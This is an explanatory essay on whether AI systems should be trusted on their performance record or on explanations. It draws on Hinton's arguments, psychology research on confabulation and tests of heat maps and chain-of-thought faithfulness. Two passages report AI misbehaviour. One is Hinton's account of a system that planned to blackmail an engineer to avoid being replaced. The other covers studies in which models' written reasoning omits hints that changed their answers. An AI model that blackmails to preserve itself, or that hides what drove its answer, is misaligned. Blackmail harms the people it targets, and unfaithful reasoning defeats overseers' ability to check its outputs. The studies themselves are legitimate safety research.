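# Should people trust AI systems on their track record or on explanations of their reasoning?

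## What does it mean to trust an AI system on its record rather than on an explanation?

Artificial intelligence systems read medical scans, score loan applications and steer cars. Most of the capable ones are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called weights, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can read those weights and explain in ordinary words why the system labelled a particular scan "cancer". A doctor acting on the result can look at how often the system has been right before or ask for the reasons behind this result. Researchers, doctors, lawyers and regulators disagree about which matters more, and about whether a system that gives no reasons should be used at all.

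### Hinton's case for the record

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of trusting AI systems on their record. He explained his view in a December 2018 interview with *Wired*. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) reprints his answers at length. Hinton said that he was no expert on social policy but did know something about whether regulators should insist on explanations, and he thought such a rule would be "a complete disaster". He argued that people cannot explain how they do most of what they do. Employers, for example, hire partly on things they can quantify and partly on gut feeling, and if you ask them to explain a decision, "you are forcing them to make up a story". A neural network that detects pedestrians is similarly hard to explain, because it relies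 on about a billion numbers extracted from its training images. If simple rules could identify a pedestrian, he said, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

He proposed instead to regulate the systems on how they perform. People would run experiments to see whether a system is biased, or whether it would kill fewer people than a human driver. If it kept getting into difficulties, they would conclude that it isn't much good, as they would with a person.

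Hinton had made the same point that year. University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* discusses companion articles on AI that he and David Naylor, a physician, wrote for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In response to the worry that doctors would be acting on AI verdicts nobody can explain, Hinton wrote a "2" on a sheet of paper and asked what made it a two. He said that people will name some features if pushed, but that he can show them handwritten twos with none of those features. Radiologists, he said, have the same difficulty explaining how they read a scan.

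Hinton's example of recognising a digit is a good example of a judgement made in an instant, with no steps that anyone could report. A diagnosis usually involves some recognition of this kind, but the doctor also compares the scan with last year's, looks at the patient's history and decides what to rule out first. Doctors can write those steps down, so Hinton's example does not apply to them.

Hinton has since restated the view in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), a machine-made transcript. He describes a yes-or-no question on which the data hold 600,000 weak regularities that point to yes and 300,000 of equal strength that point to no. The answer is clearly yes, but no handful of regularities settles it. An explanation that listed ten would name real causes of the answer and leave out 599,990 others. Hinton concluded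 that nobody should expect a simple explanation when the evidence is like this. This argument is stronger than his 2018 one because it needs no premise about human psychology. But he called his own numbers an extreme case. In a field where three or four strong factors decide most outcomes, a short explanation could be both true and nearly complete.

In October 2025 Hinton was still using people as his example. In a conversation with Yascha Mounk published by Persuasion, he offered a choice between two absurd claims, that all dogs are female and all cats male, or that all dogs are male and all cats female. He said that most men in our culture immediately find the second more natural, without any reasoning, and that logic cannot explain why. He mentioned in passing that dogs are noisy and chase cats, which sounds like a reason. His point is roughly that people find it hard to tell from the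 inside whether such a reason actually led to their choice or came to mind afterwards.

Hinton's remarks in One Decision's July podcast episode, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), are harder to reconcile with the rest. He noted that current systems often work through a task in written English before answering, "so we can see what it's thinking". He would not be surprised if they came to use a language of their own, and then people would have no idea what the systems were thinking. He described a system that read about an engineer's affair in his emails, learned that the engineer was about to replace it, and produced a plan to blackmail him. Hinton did not take back what he said in 2018 or call for an explainability rule, but he sees a use for readable reasoning that a performance record cannot serve. Testers can let a pedestrian detector fail thousands of times on stored images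 and count the failures, but they have no failures to count for a harm that a system has not yet done and that would be too serious to allow even once.

Other people in the field share the 2018 position. Nabla, a company that sells AI software to clinicians, reports a conversation that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, had with the cardiologist Eric Topol. LeCun said that people who take a cab trust the driver's brain although nobody can explain it, and he put testing and clinical trials ahead of explainability for medical AI. Some doctors agree. In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study of intensive care medicine in 24 countries, one physician would be comfortable with an unexplained system if there were evidence that it works. Another, from anaesthesia, pointed out that his specialty already relies on monitors with patented algorithms: "We just get a number."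 A third thought everybody would be happy until the system stopped working or somebody used it on cases it was not meant for. Interviews like these show that some doctors hold such views, but not how many do.

Hinton's remarks also drew an immediate rebuke from Heather Roff, then at the University of Cambridge. Swofford and Champod quote her as calling it dangerous for a technical expert to stand apart from social policy, because technology is not value neutral. She was criticizing Hinton's disclaimer more than his proposal, but her objection also applies to the proposal, because somebody has to choose what "performs well" means. A lending system can make fewer errors overall but more about one group of applicants, and experiments can't determine whether that is an improvement.

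### Black boxes, explanations and records

A black box is a system whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) gives two reasons, taken from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, why a system may be a black box. Its owner may keep the workings secret, or they may be too complex for any human to comprehend. Hinton's argument justifies the lack of an explanation only when the system is too complex. It does not cover a company that keeps a simple formula secret, because that formula could be explained. The anaesthetist's monitor may well be such a case.

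Sokol and Flach also treat opacity as a matter of degree. A small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow for a reader who knows what the questions mean. The same reader cannot follow a large enough tree, even though every branch is visible. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, a 2026 paper, borrows a distinction between training opacity and inference opacity from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters, while inference opacity means that they cannot say why the model turns a given input into a given output. A patient who wants to know "why this diagnosis?" faces inference opacity, which is also the subject of most of the dispute about explanations.

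People use the word "explanation" for three different things. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output, so the model itself is the explanation. An example is a risk score that adds two points for high blood pressure and one for smoking. A post hoc explanation is an account of an output produced afterwards by a separate method. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), the preprint of the 2026 paper, describes such methods as reverse-engineering an explanation from the black box's past inputs and outputs. A typical method changes parts of the input and reports which parts affected the output most. Sokol and Flach warn that the result can misrepresent the system it describes. The third kind is the system's own account, which is the text a chatbot writes on the way to an answer or when a user asks why it gave that answer.

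An explanation of any of these kinds is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. A person who sincerely gives a false account of why she did something is confabulating, and when Hinton says people "make up a story", he is claiming that they do this routinely. Faithfulness is different from being convincing and from giving someone grounds to accept the output. Sokol and Flach cite Biran and McKeown's definition of justification as conveying why we should believe that a prediction is correct, which need not match how the system works. A track record is a justification in that sense. It helps people judge whether to believe the diagnosis but doesn't show what in the scan led to it.

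Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is the expectation that a system will get right what one needs it to get right, while reliance is acting on its output as if it were correct. A nurse whose hospital orders her to follow a triage program relies on it even if she does not trust it. Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. High average accuracy is not enough for this, because someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95 times in 100 will also accept the five errors.

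A track record is the counted successes and failures of a system on cases whose right answer became known. A lender that never finds out which applicants would have repaid has a history of decisions but no record of how good they were. Trust by association is relying on a system because of what it is connected with, such as its maker, its certifier, its expert users or earlier systems like it. People easily confuse the two. LeCun's cab passenger, for example, has never seen the driver's accident figures. She relies on the licence on the dashboard, the firm's name on the door and the many cab rides with other drivers that ended well.

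American courts have had to decide how far a program's track record can substitute for an explanation of how it works. Swofford and Champod draw on the legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried's analysis of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples and produces a statistic on whether a defendant contributed to the mixture. The manufacturer claims its source code as a trade secret, but courts have largely admitted the results on the basis of validation studies, because the rules of evidence require showing that the process "produces an accurate result". Imwinkelried thinks they were right to do so, but he would let the defence argue, with expert testimony, that its case lies at or beyond the edge of what the studies covered. If the judge agreed, the manufacturer would have to either let the defence test the program on the condition missing from the studies or hand over the code.

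### The argument in premises

Hinton never set his view out as a formal argument, but his two answers of 2018 contain one:

1. People cannot truthfully explain most of their judgements.
2. We trust people all the same, on the strength of how they perform.
3. We should hold machines to the standard that we apply to people.
4. We can measure how machines perform.
5. So we should judge AI systems by their measured performance, and should not require explanations of them.

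Swofford and Champod cite a 2000 meta-analysis in which Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found that statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate, on average, than clinicians' judgement, which they could only have learned by counting. Hinton said in 2024 that machines are easier to examine than people, because engineers can freeze a network's weights and test it for bias, whereas people who notice they are being examined change how they behave. Freezing the weights stops the system from learning during the test, but it does not guarantee that the system will treat test cases and real ones alike. Advocates of the record also disagree about what it should consist of. LeCun wants clinical trials. Naylor told the University of Toronto that most of these tools are diagnostic tests or predictive indices, which cannot reasonably go through the same trials as treatments, though hospitals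 do have to validate them and assess their impact. Radiology, where Hinton's own 2016 forecast proved too early, has figures that show how much such measurements can establish, though they establish less when the next patient differs from the patients measured.

Holding AI systems and people to one standard seems fair, and Hinton has a further reason for it. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that today's large AI systems are much more similar to people than to computer programs. But people do ask each other for reasons, sometimes for purposes that accuracy does not serve. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses decisions in which doctors propose to stop a treatment because they judge that it can no longer help. A black box might predict the outcome more accurately than a doctor who can explain her judgment, and the paper allows that the extra accuracy may make up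 for the lack of explanation. Yet research on disputes over these decisions finds that they often arise from uncertainty about whether the main reason for stopping is that the treatment is futile or that the hospital is rationing it. A more accurate survival forecast does not resolve that uncertainty. Asking AI systems for explanations need not be a prejudice against machines if the explanations resolve such questions or help users catch errors, but Hinton's charge of a double standard looks much stronger if they do neither.

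The cab ride counts against the claim that we trust people on their performance. Few patients have seen their surgeon's results, so they go by her training, her hospital and the colleague who referred them. If we judged AI systems the same way, we could trust one because of its maker's name, which is a much looser standard than the one Hinton proposed. Even a patient who had seen the results would face the philosophical question of whether a source's reliability is enough to justify believing what it says in a particular case.

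The comparison between people and machines rests on the claim that people cannot reliably explain their own reasoning. Legge (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, assumes the opposite when contrasting AI with human problem-solvers, "whose reasoning can be articulated and examined". Hinton supports the claim with two examples, a handwritten digit and a puzzle about cats and dogs. Psychologists have gone further with experiments in which they knew what had influenced a person's choice and then asked the person to explain the choice.

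## How accurately can people explain their own choices?

### Causes that people overlook

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported the most famous of these experiments, which they disguised as a consumer survey. Fifty-two passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row, picked the pair they thought was the best quality and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

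In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, hoping they would say "Tide". Across eight such tests, memorising the word pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

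People can also credit the wrong cause. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for some minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped them and that the swinging cord had not.

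Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer "why did you do that?" by working out what would plausibly make somebody do it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. His answer may well be true, but on this view he inferred it rather than observing it in his own mind, and anyone else could have made the same guess.

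Nisbett and Bellows tested that prediction with a job application. Participants read the file of a woman who wanted to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, and then said how each fact had influenced each rating.

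For intelligence, participants' reports of how facts in the file influenced their ratings correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlations for the other ratings were much lower: −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. A second group, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence a person. Their guesses were about as accurate as the first group's reports, both for intelligence (0.98) and for the other ratings.

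Hinton used hiring as one of his examples in 2018, and the result fits what he said about it fairly well. The participants wrongly explained their gut feelings about the applicant but correctly explained why they thought her clever. Nisbett and Wilson would add that asking them was pointless even when they were right, because an outsider could have given the same explanation.

There are good reasons not to take these experiments at face value, several of which Nisbett and Wilson gave themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The factor the experimenters varied may also have been only one of several causes, so a participant who named another could have been right. This matters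 a lot in the detergent experiment. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer without any cue, then about half of those who gave it after memorising the pair did not need the cue. A student who said that his mother uses Tide may therefore have been telling the truth, and we can't tell from the experiment which students were wrong.

The job-application experiment has a similar problem. Each of its correlations covers just five facts about the applicant, and compares how much readers said each fact influenced them, on average, with its average effect. If one reader was swayed by the applicant's looks and another was not, both could report this correctly, but the averages would not show that they were right. Critics replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests and had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. When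 the critics reanalysed the job-application data, they found clear evidence that participants had access to their own reasoning.

The philosophy paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who take the stocking experiment as proof that introspection is untrustworthy misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper who says she liked how sheer the stockings were may be accurately describing what she was thinking about. The stockings' position affected her choice without entering her thoughts, so introspection could not have revealed its effect.

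That may be a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with explanations. An applicant who asks why a company turned her down wants to know what made the difference, including anything the manager never consciously considered. If her accent made the difference, a list of the manager's thoughts that omits it is an unfaithful explanation, even if the list is honest.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

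Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet nobody was running a research programme that continued it. Hall and Johansson's team had developed a method that can detect when an individual gives a false reason.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

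Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%, after the researchers excluded two people who had seen how the trick worked. Counting everything they said in interviews afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants did not notice more swaps when the two faces were less alike. Even those who could look at dissimilar faces for as long as they liked noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time.

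People who missed the swap explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that could not have been the real ones, such as liking a woman's dark hair when they had originally picked a blonde. Independent raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between those and explanations of real choices. A few people gave what must have been their original reason, such as liking a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding was not smiling.

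Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switches but were too polite to say so. The researchers asked increasingly specific questions, described the trick and then let anyone who now claimed to have noticed it pick out the switched photographs. They also asked people who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice such a swap in an imaginary experiment. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would. People also miss switches in taste and smell. When experimenters secretly switched jams and teas, people noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

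It is harder to tell why these people missed the swap. They may never have taken in the faces properly, or they may have forgotten the face they chose during the roughly two seconds it was out of sight. Johansson and colleagues consider both possibilities, but object that immediately forgetting the basis of a choice doesn't fit standard theories of decision-making. But if a participant did forget, she was mistaken about which face she had chosen, and she might have explained her choice correctly if the experimenter had given her the right photograph. Participants also had little reason to suspect a swap, and the researchers had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them.

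Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of their results, in which false explanations are normal and any claim that an explanation is true has to be argued for. The experiment does not establish this, because nobody could check the explanations of the real choices, and most of them may have been true. But the explanations of real and swapped choices sounded alike, so confidence and detail do not prove that an explanation is true.

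People who have had surgery to separate the two halves of the brain, a treatment for severe epilepsy, provide a more extreme case. After the surgery, an experimenter can show a picture to one half without the other half seeing it, and in most people only the left half can speak. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed the left half of one patient's brain a chicken claw and the right half a snow scene, then asked him to pick related pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half had not seen the snow, but it immediately gave a reason for the shovel. Gazzaniga later called the system that produces such explanations "the interpreter".

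This is one of the clearest known cases of confabulation, because the experimenters knew exactly what information the speaker lacked. But the evidence comes from very few patients, all of whom had a long history of epilepsy before the operation, and in people with intact brains the two halves exchange information. The case shows that a person can invent a reason without noticing, but not how often healthy people do so when the real reason is available to them.

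### Weighing things deliberately

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters hid the real cause of a choice or switched its outcome. Many of the choices people ask each other to explain involve no such manipulation. For example, a friend might ask why you took one flat over another. You probably compared their size, rent and location, and knew at the time that you were doing so.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on choices like this, with 1,144 people in the United States. In the first two, each person made 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, including size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby, and participants had to wait seven seconds before answering so that they would read it. The researchers told them to pay attention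 to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it later. A third experiment used real films, which users of a film website had rated for plot, dialogue and so on. Participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked, to give them a reason to take their choices seriously.

The researchers then calculated from the 100 choices how much each attribute had mattered to each person. In the standard model, a person gives each home a value that is a weighted sum:

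V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is the home's score on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and w is how much the person cares about it. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555 to her. A home with a perfect kitchen that scores 0.3 for size is worth 0.225 + 0.20 = 0.425, so she chooses the first. The researchers can't see her weights, but they can estimate them by finding the ones that best reproduce her choices.

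People also take shortcuts. Some go by a single attribute, some treat everything they care about as equally important, and some note which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of these shortcuts and their combinations, and found that the full weighted sum best described only 40% of participants. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, so they could easily have misjudged someone who took a shortcut and described it honestly.

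Finally, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. For each person, the researchers correlated the ratings with the calculated weights. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first experiment on homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films.

The averages are only a little lower without the participants who had looked at only one attribute, who may have found this easy. With the homes, around half of the participants had looked at only one. Morris and colleagues recruited observers for two further experiments, and each figure for observers is the participants' own average minus the difference between the two groups.

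| | Homes, same 100 choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and calculated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for matched observers | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |
| People who described their whole method correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

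Nisbett and Wilson argued that an accurate report is no evidence of self-knowledge if an outsider can match it. To compare participants with outsiders, Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observer a bonus for correctly working out how that person had made them. The participants were offered no bonus. The observers did reasonably well, since anyone who sees a person repeatedly choose the larger home can tell that the person cares about size. But the participants did clearly better. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films.

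People therefore knew something about their choices that the choices alone did not reveal. Morris and colleagues think people were probably directly aware of how they were deciding, but acknowledge other possibilities. For example, someone may know from past experience that she hates small homes, while an observer lacks that memory. If such memories fully explained the result, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have given more accurate reports, and observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race should have guessed better, but neither happened.

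Decision scientists had not expected people to do so well. When Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation, their average guess was 0.44. The highest guess was 0.80, made by three of them, and senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average of 0.32. Many experts seem to have thought the 1970s experiments covered far more than they did. People are better at saying what they cared about than at saying how they combined it, and the experts did correctly predict that only about 36% would describe their whole method accurately.

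These results have limits too. Real homes rarely come with a table of nine separate attributes, and people may find it harder to tell what influenced them when nobody has listed the possibilities. Individual accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the rest. Morris and colleagues warn that people choosing between other people might not see their own biases, or might not want to admit them. This is a serious problem for applying the findings to hiring.

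Both sets of findings could be true of the same person. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order in which the two homes appeared, so a slight preference for the home on the right would have shown up as noise, not as a weight on any attribute. Someone could report her nine weights almost perfectly and still not know that, like the stocking shoppers, she favored the option on the right.

### What a radiologist could tell you

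Hinton's claim holds up well for perception, which a radiologist relies on before she can weigh what she sees. *Self-Knowledge*, a research review by Wilson and Dunn, includes perception among the mental processes that consciousness cannot reach. Nisbett and Wilson remarked that it would be absurd to ask people how far they relied on converging parallel lines when judging a distance, and even their critics would have trouble disputing that. Recognising a face may be the nearest everyday equivalent to spotting a tumour, and people are inaccurate about which features they use to do it. A radiologist who says a shadow looked malignant because of its ragged edge could be right about the reason, but her saying so is weak evidence for it.

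She may also be unaware of some influences on her judgement, as the shoppers were of the position of the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially unlikely to notice order and contrast effects, such as when an object looks bigger because the one before it was small. This could happen to someone who measures nodules all morning, and she would be unlikely to mention it in her report.

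But doctors can write down the later steps of a diagnosis, such as weighing the risk of a biopsy against the risk of waiting, and these steps are much more like comparing homes in a table.

The closest evidence on experts comes from clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein of studies in which such experts judged a series of cases and then said how much they had relied on each piece of information. The psychologists diagnosed patients from their scores on a standard personality questionnaire. The researchers compared the weights the experts reported with weights calculated from their judgements, much as Morris and colleagues later did. Slovic and Lichtenstein found "serious discrepancies" in every study that allowed the comparison, and concluded that the experts had poor insight into how they made their judgements.

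Nisbett and Wilson were struck that nearly all the studies found at least some agreement between the weights experts reported and the weights they used. They attributed this to training, since a psychologist learns which scores should count towards which diagnosis and could recite the weights before seeing a patient. They proposed asking each expert what weights a colleague uses, to see whether his reports about himself are any more accurate. Morris and colleagues ran a similar check with their observers, but on members of the public choosing homes and films.

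A trained expert's explanation may therefore be correct because he followed the rules he was taught, even if he has no special insight into his own mind. Such an explanation is still useful to a patient, but it would fail when it matters most, which is when the expert departed from the rules without realising it. Also, none of these experts was reading images. The psychologists started from a page of scores, whereas the radiologist first has to get her information from the picture, and the studies didn't test how well she can report that step.

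In a 2021 report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out four principles for explainable AI and then asked how well people meet them. A system should give an explanation, its audience should be able to understand the explanation, the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge.

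People do give explanations, but NIST points out that doing so can make their judgements worse. As people become experts, more of what they do becomes automatic and harder to put into words, and stating a judgement explicitly can interfere with it. For instance, people are poor at saying outright whether someone is lying, but do better when the same judgement is drawn out indirectly. Research on juries also found that most kinds of explanation forensic scientists give are misleading or easy to misunderstand. People did best on the fourth principle. They are bad at ranking themselves against others, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts better than chance whether it is correct.

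NIST was harsher about whether explanations reflect the real process, calling people's explanations of their own judgements "largely unreliable". Its evidence included choice blindness and the studies of face recognition. It also cited a finding that brain activity can signal a decision up to ten seconds before the person is aware of it, but someone who learns of her decision late could still be right about her reasons. NIST's verdict came four years before the experiments of Morris and colleagues and now looks too broad. It fits recognition and hidden influences much better than it fits deliberate comparison.

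### The premise that survives

No experiment has shown that people cannot truthfully explain most of their judgements, which was the first premise of Hinton's argument. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, Morris and colleagues used a task that may have made it easy to be right, and nobody has taken a representative sample of the judgements people make in a day. A narrower version of the premise is defensible. People generally cannot say how they recognised something, and they often miss influences that they would not think of as reasons. When they deliberately compare options on features they can name, they can often say which features mattered to them, and they know this better than somebody who watched them choose.

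People can probably explain their decisions better than they can explain how they recognize things. They can't reliably say how they recognize a handwritten two, to use Hinton's example, and a radiologist probably can't reliably say why a shadow on a scan looks like cancer. But if a patient asks her doctor why he advises surgery now instead of another scan in three months, he can probably tell her a good part of the truth.

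## Do the explanations that AI systems give match what they compute?

Psychologists had to swap photographs or hide the real cause of a choice to catch people giving false reasons. Researchers can check an AI system's explanations more easily, because they can run a network thousands of times on slightly different versions of one image, replace its weights with random numbers, or edit its internal activity mid-computation. Many widely used explanations do badly on these tests, although language models can report more about their own workings than those failures suggest.

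An explanation can look right without being faithful to what the system computes. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, calls an explanation plausible if it agrees with what a clinician expects. Suppose a program for detecting collapsed lungs has learned to look for the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful heat map would highlight the drain, which would look wrong to a radiologist. If the map highlighted the lung instead, it would look right, and the radiologist could not tell from the map alone that it was unfaithful.

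### Masking parts of the image

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a widely used post hoc method that needs no access to a model's weights. Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.9 for pneumonia. LIME explains the score in five steps:

1. It divides the image into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the image and masks a different selection of patches in each.
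3. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
4. It fits a simple formula to those scores, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original.
5. It highlights the patches that have the largest weights in the formula.

The formula is usually a weighted sum, much like the one that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices of homes:

g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is masked, and w is how much the patch seems to add to the score.

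The scores LIME records are the model's actual responses to the masked copies, but the formula fitted to those scores only approximates them. For example, an X-ray might have two suspicious patches, and the model might give a score of 0.9 when at least one is visible and 0.1 when both are masked. If all four possible copies count equally, the best-fitting formula is 0.3 + 0.4z₁ + 0.4z₂. The formula adds 0.4 for each patch, although masking just one doesn't change the model's score. It also gives 1.1 for the intact image, which is impossible for a probability. Someone who sees only the two highlighted patches can't detect these errors.

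LIME's results can also change with its settings, and other methods may highlight different parts of the same scan because they define importance differently. The review warns radiologists against choosing whichever result matches their own reading. An explanation chosen that way doesn't give the radiologist an independent check on the model, because she selected it for agreeing with her.

### Heat maps

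Saliency maps, the explanations that radiologists see most often, are coloured overlays that mark the regions of an image that mattered most to a prediction. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods for drawing them, works backwards from the model's score to a late layer of the network, where internal detectors still correspond roughly to places in the image. It calculates how much a small change in each detector's activity would change the score, adds up the detectors' activity weighted by that influence, and lays the blurry result over the scan.

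In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, and drew the maps again. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map of what it has learned should change greatly. The maps from several popular methods hardly changed. Those methods were mostly tracing edges and textures, which are in the picture whatever the network has learned. Grad-CAM passed because its maps did change, but the test is easy to pass, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

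Heatmaps also did poorly in later tests on mammograms. Researchers checked whether the hottest point of each map fell inside the lesion that experts had marked. It did 41% of the time for Grad-CAM, and 30% and 35% for two related methods, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM. But this test measures plausibility, because it compares the map with a radiologist's opinion. If the model was relying on something outside the lesion, a faithful map should have missed the lesion.

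A better test is to remove the highlighted regions and see whether the model's score falls as much as the map implies. Few researchers have tested their explanations. The review cites a count of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning, published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 offered some explanation of the model's outputs, but only one formally measured how good the explanation was. An interpretable model avoids the problem, and according to the review, there is a strong argument for choosing one when it performs about as well as the black box.

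### The reasoning that a model writes down

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can explain their answers in words. Many write a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem step by step before the final answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, but it may leave out factors that determined the answer, because the model generates it with the same unreadable weights as everything else it writes.

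Researchers test this by planting a hint, much as Nisbett and Wilson planted word pairs. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer. Then they ask it again with an added line in which a Stanford professor favours a different option, which they have picked at random from those the model did not choose. If the model switches to the professor's option, the hint probably made the difference. The usual score is the share of those switches in which the written reasoning mentions the hint:

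faithfulness = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

In an influential early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote reasoning that supported A without mentioning the pattern. Biases like this one cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

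In 2025, Anthropic repeated the exercise with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%.

Those rates do not mean that three quarters of a model's everyday reasoning is false, because the researchers chose influences that a model might well leave out, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. Developers have also replaced both models several times since. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the earlier tests, describes another study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study used only hints that push a model to agree with the user. Reasoning models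 may therefore be more faithful than earlier models and still leave most hints out of their explanations.

Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out the hint makes the reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that it need not. For instance, the professor's opinion might change which facts a model writes down, and those facts might then determine the answer. The written steps would be real causes, with an earlier cause missing. The paper also points out that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it, so searching the text for the word "professor" can wrongly classify reasoning as either faithful or unfaithful. Its experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights.

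This argument resembles the defence of the stocking shoppers and has the same problem. If the reasoning omits the professor's opinion, readers cannot tell from it whether that opinion swayed the answer.

Another kind of test changes the reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing, it probably did not depend on that half. If an inserted mistake leads to a wrong answer, the answer did depend on the text. A chain of thought can pass this test and fail the hint test, because an answer can depend on every written step and also on something the model left out. How faithful a model's reasoning is also varies with the task, so a single percentage cannot summarize it.

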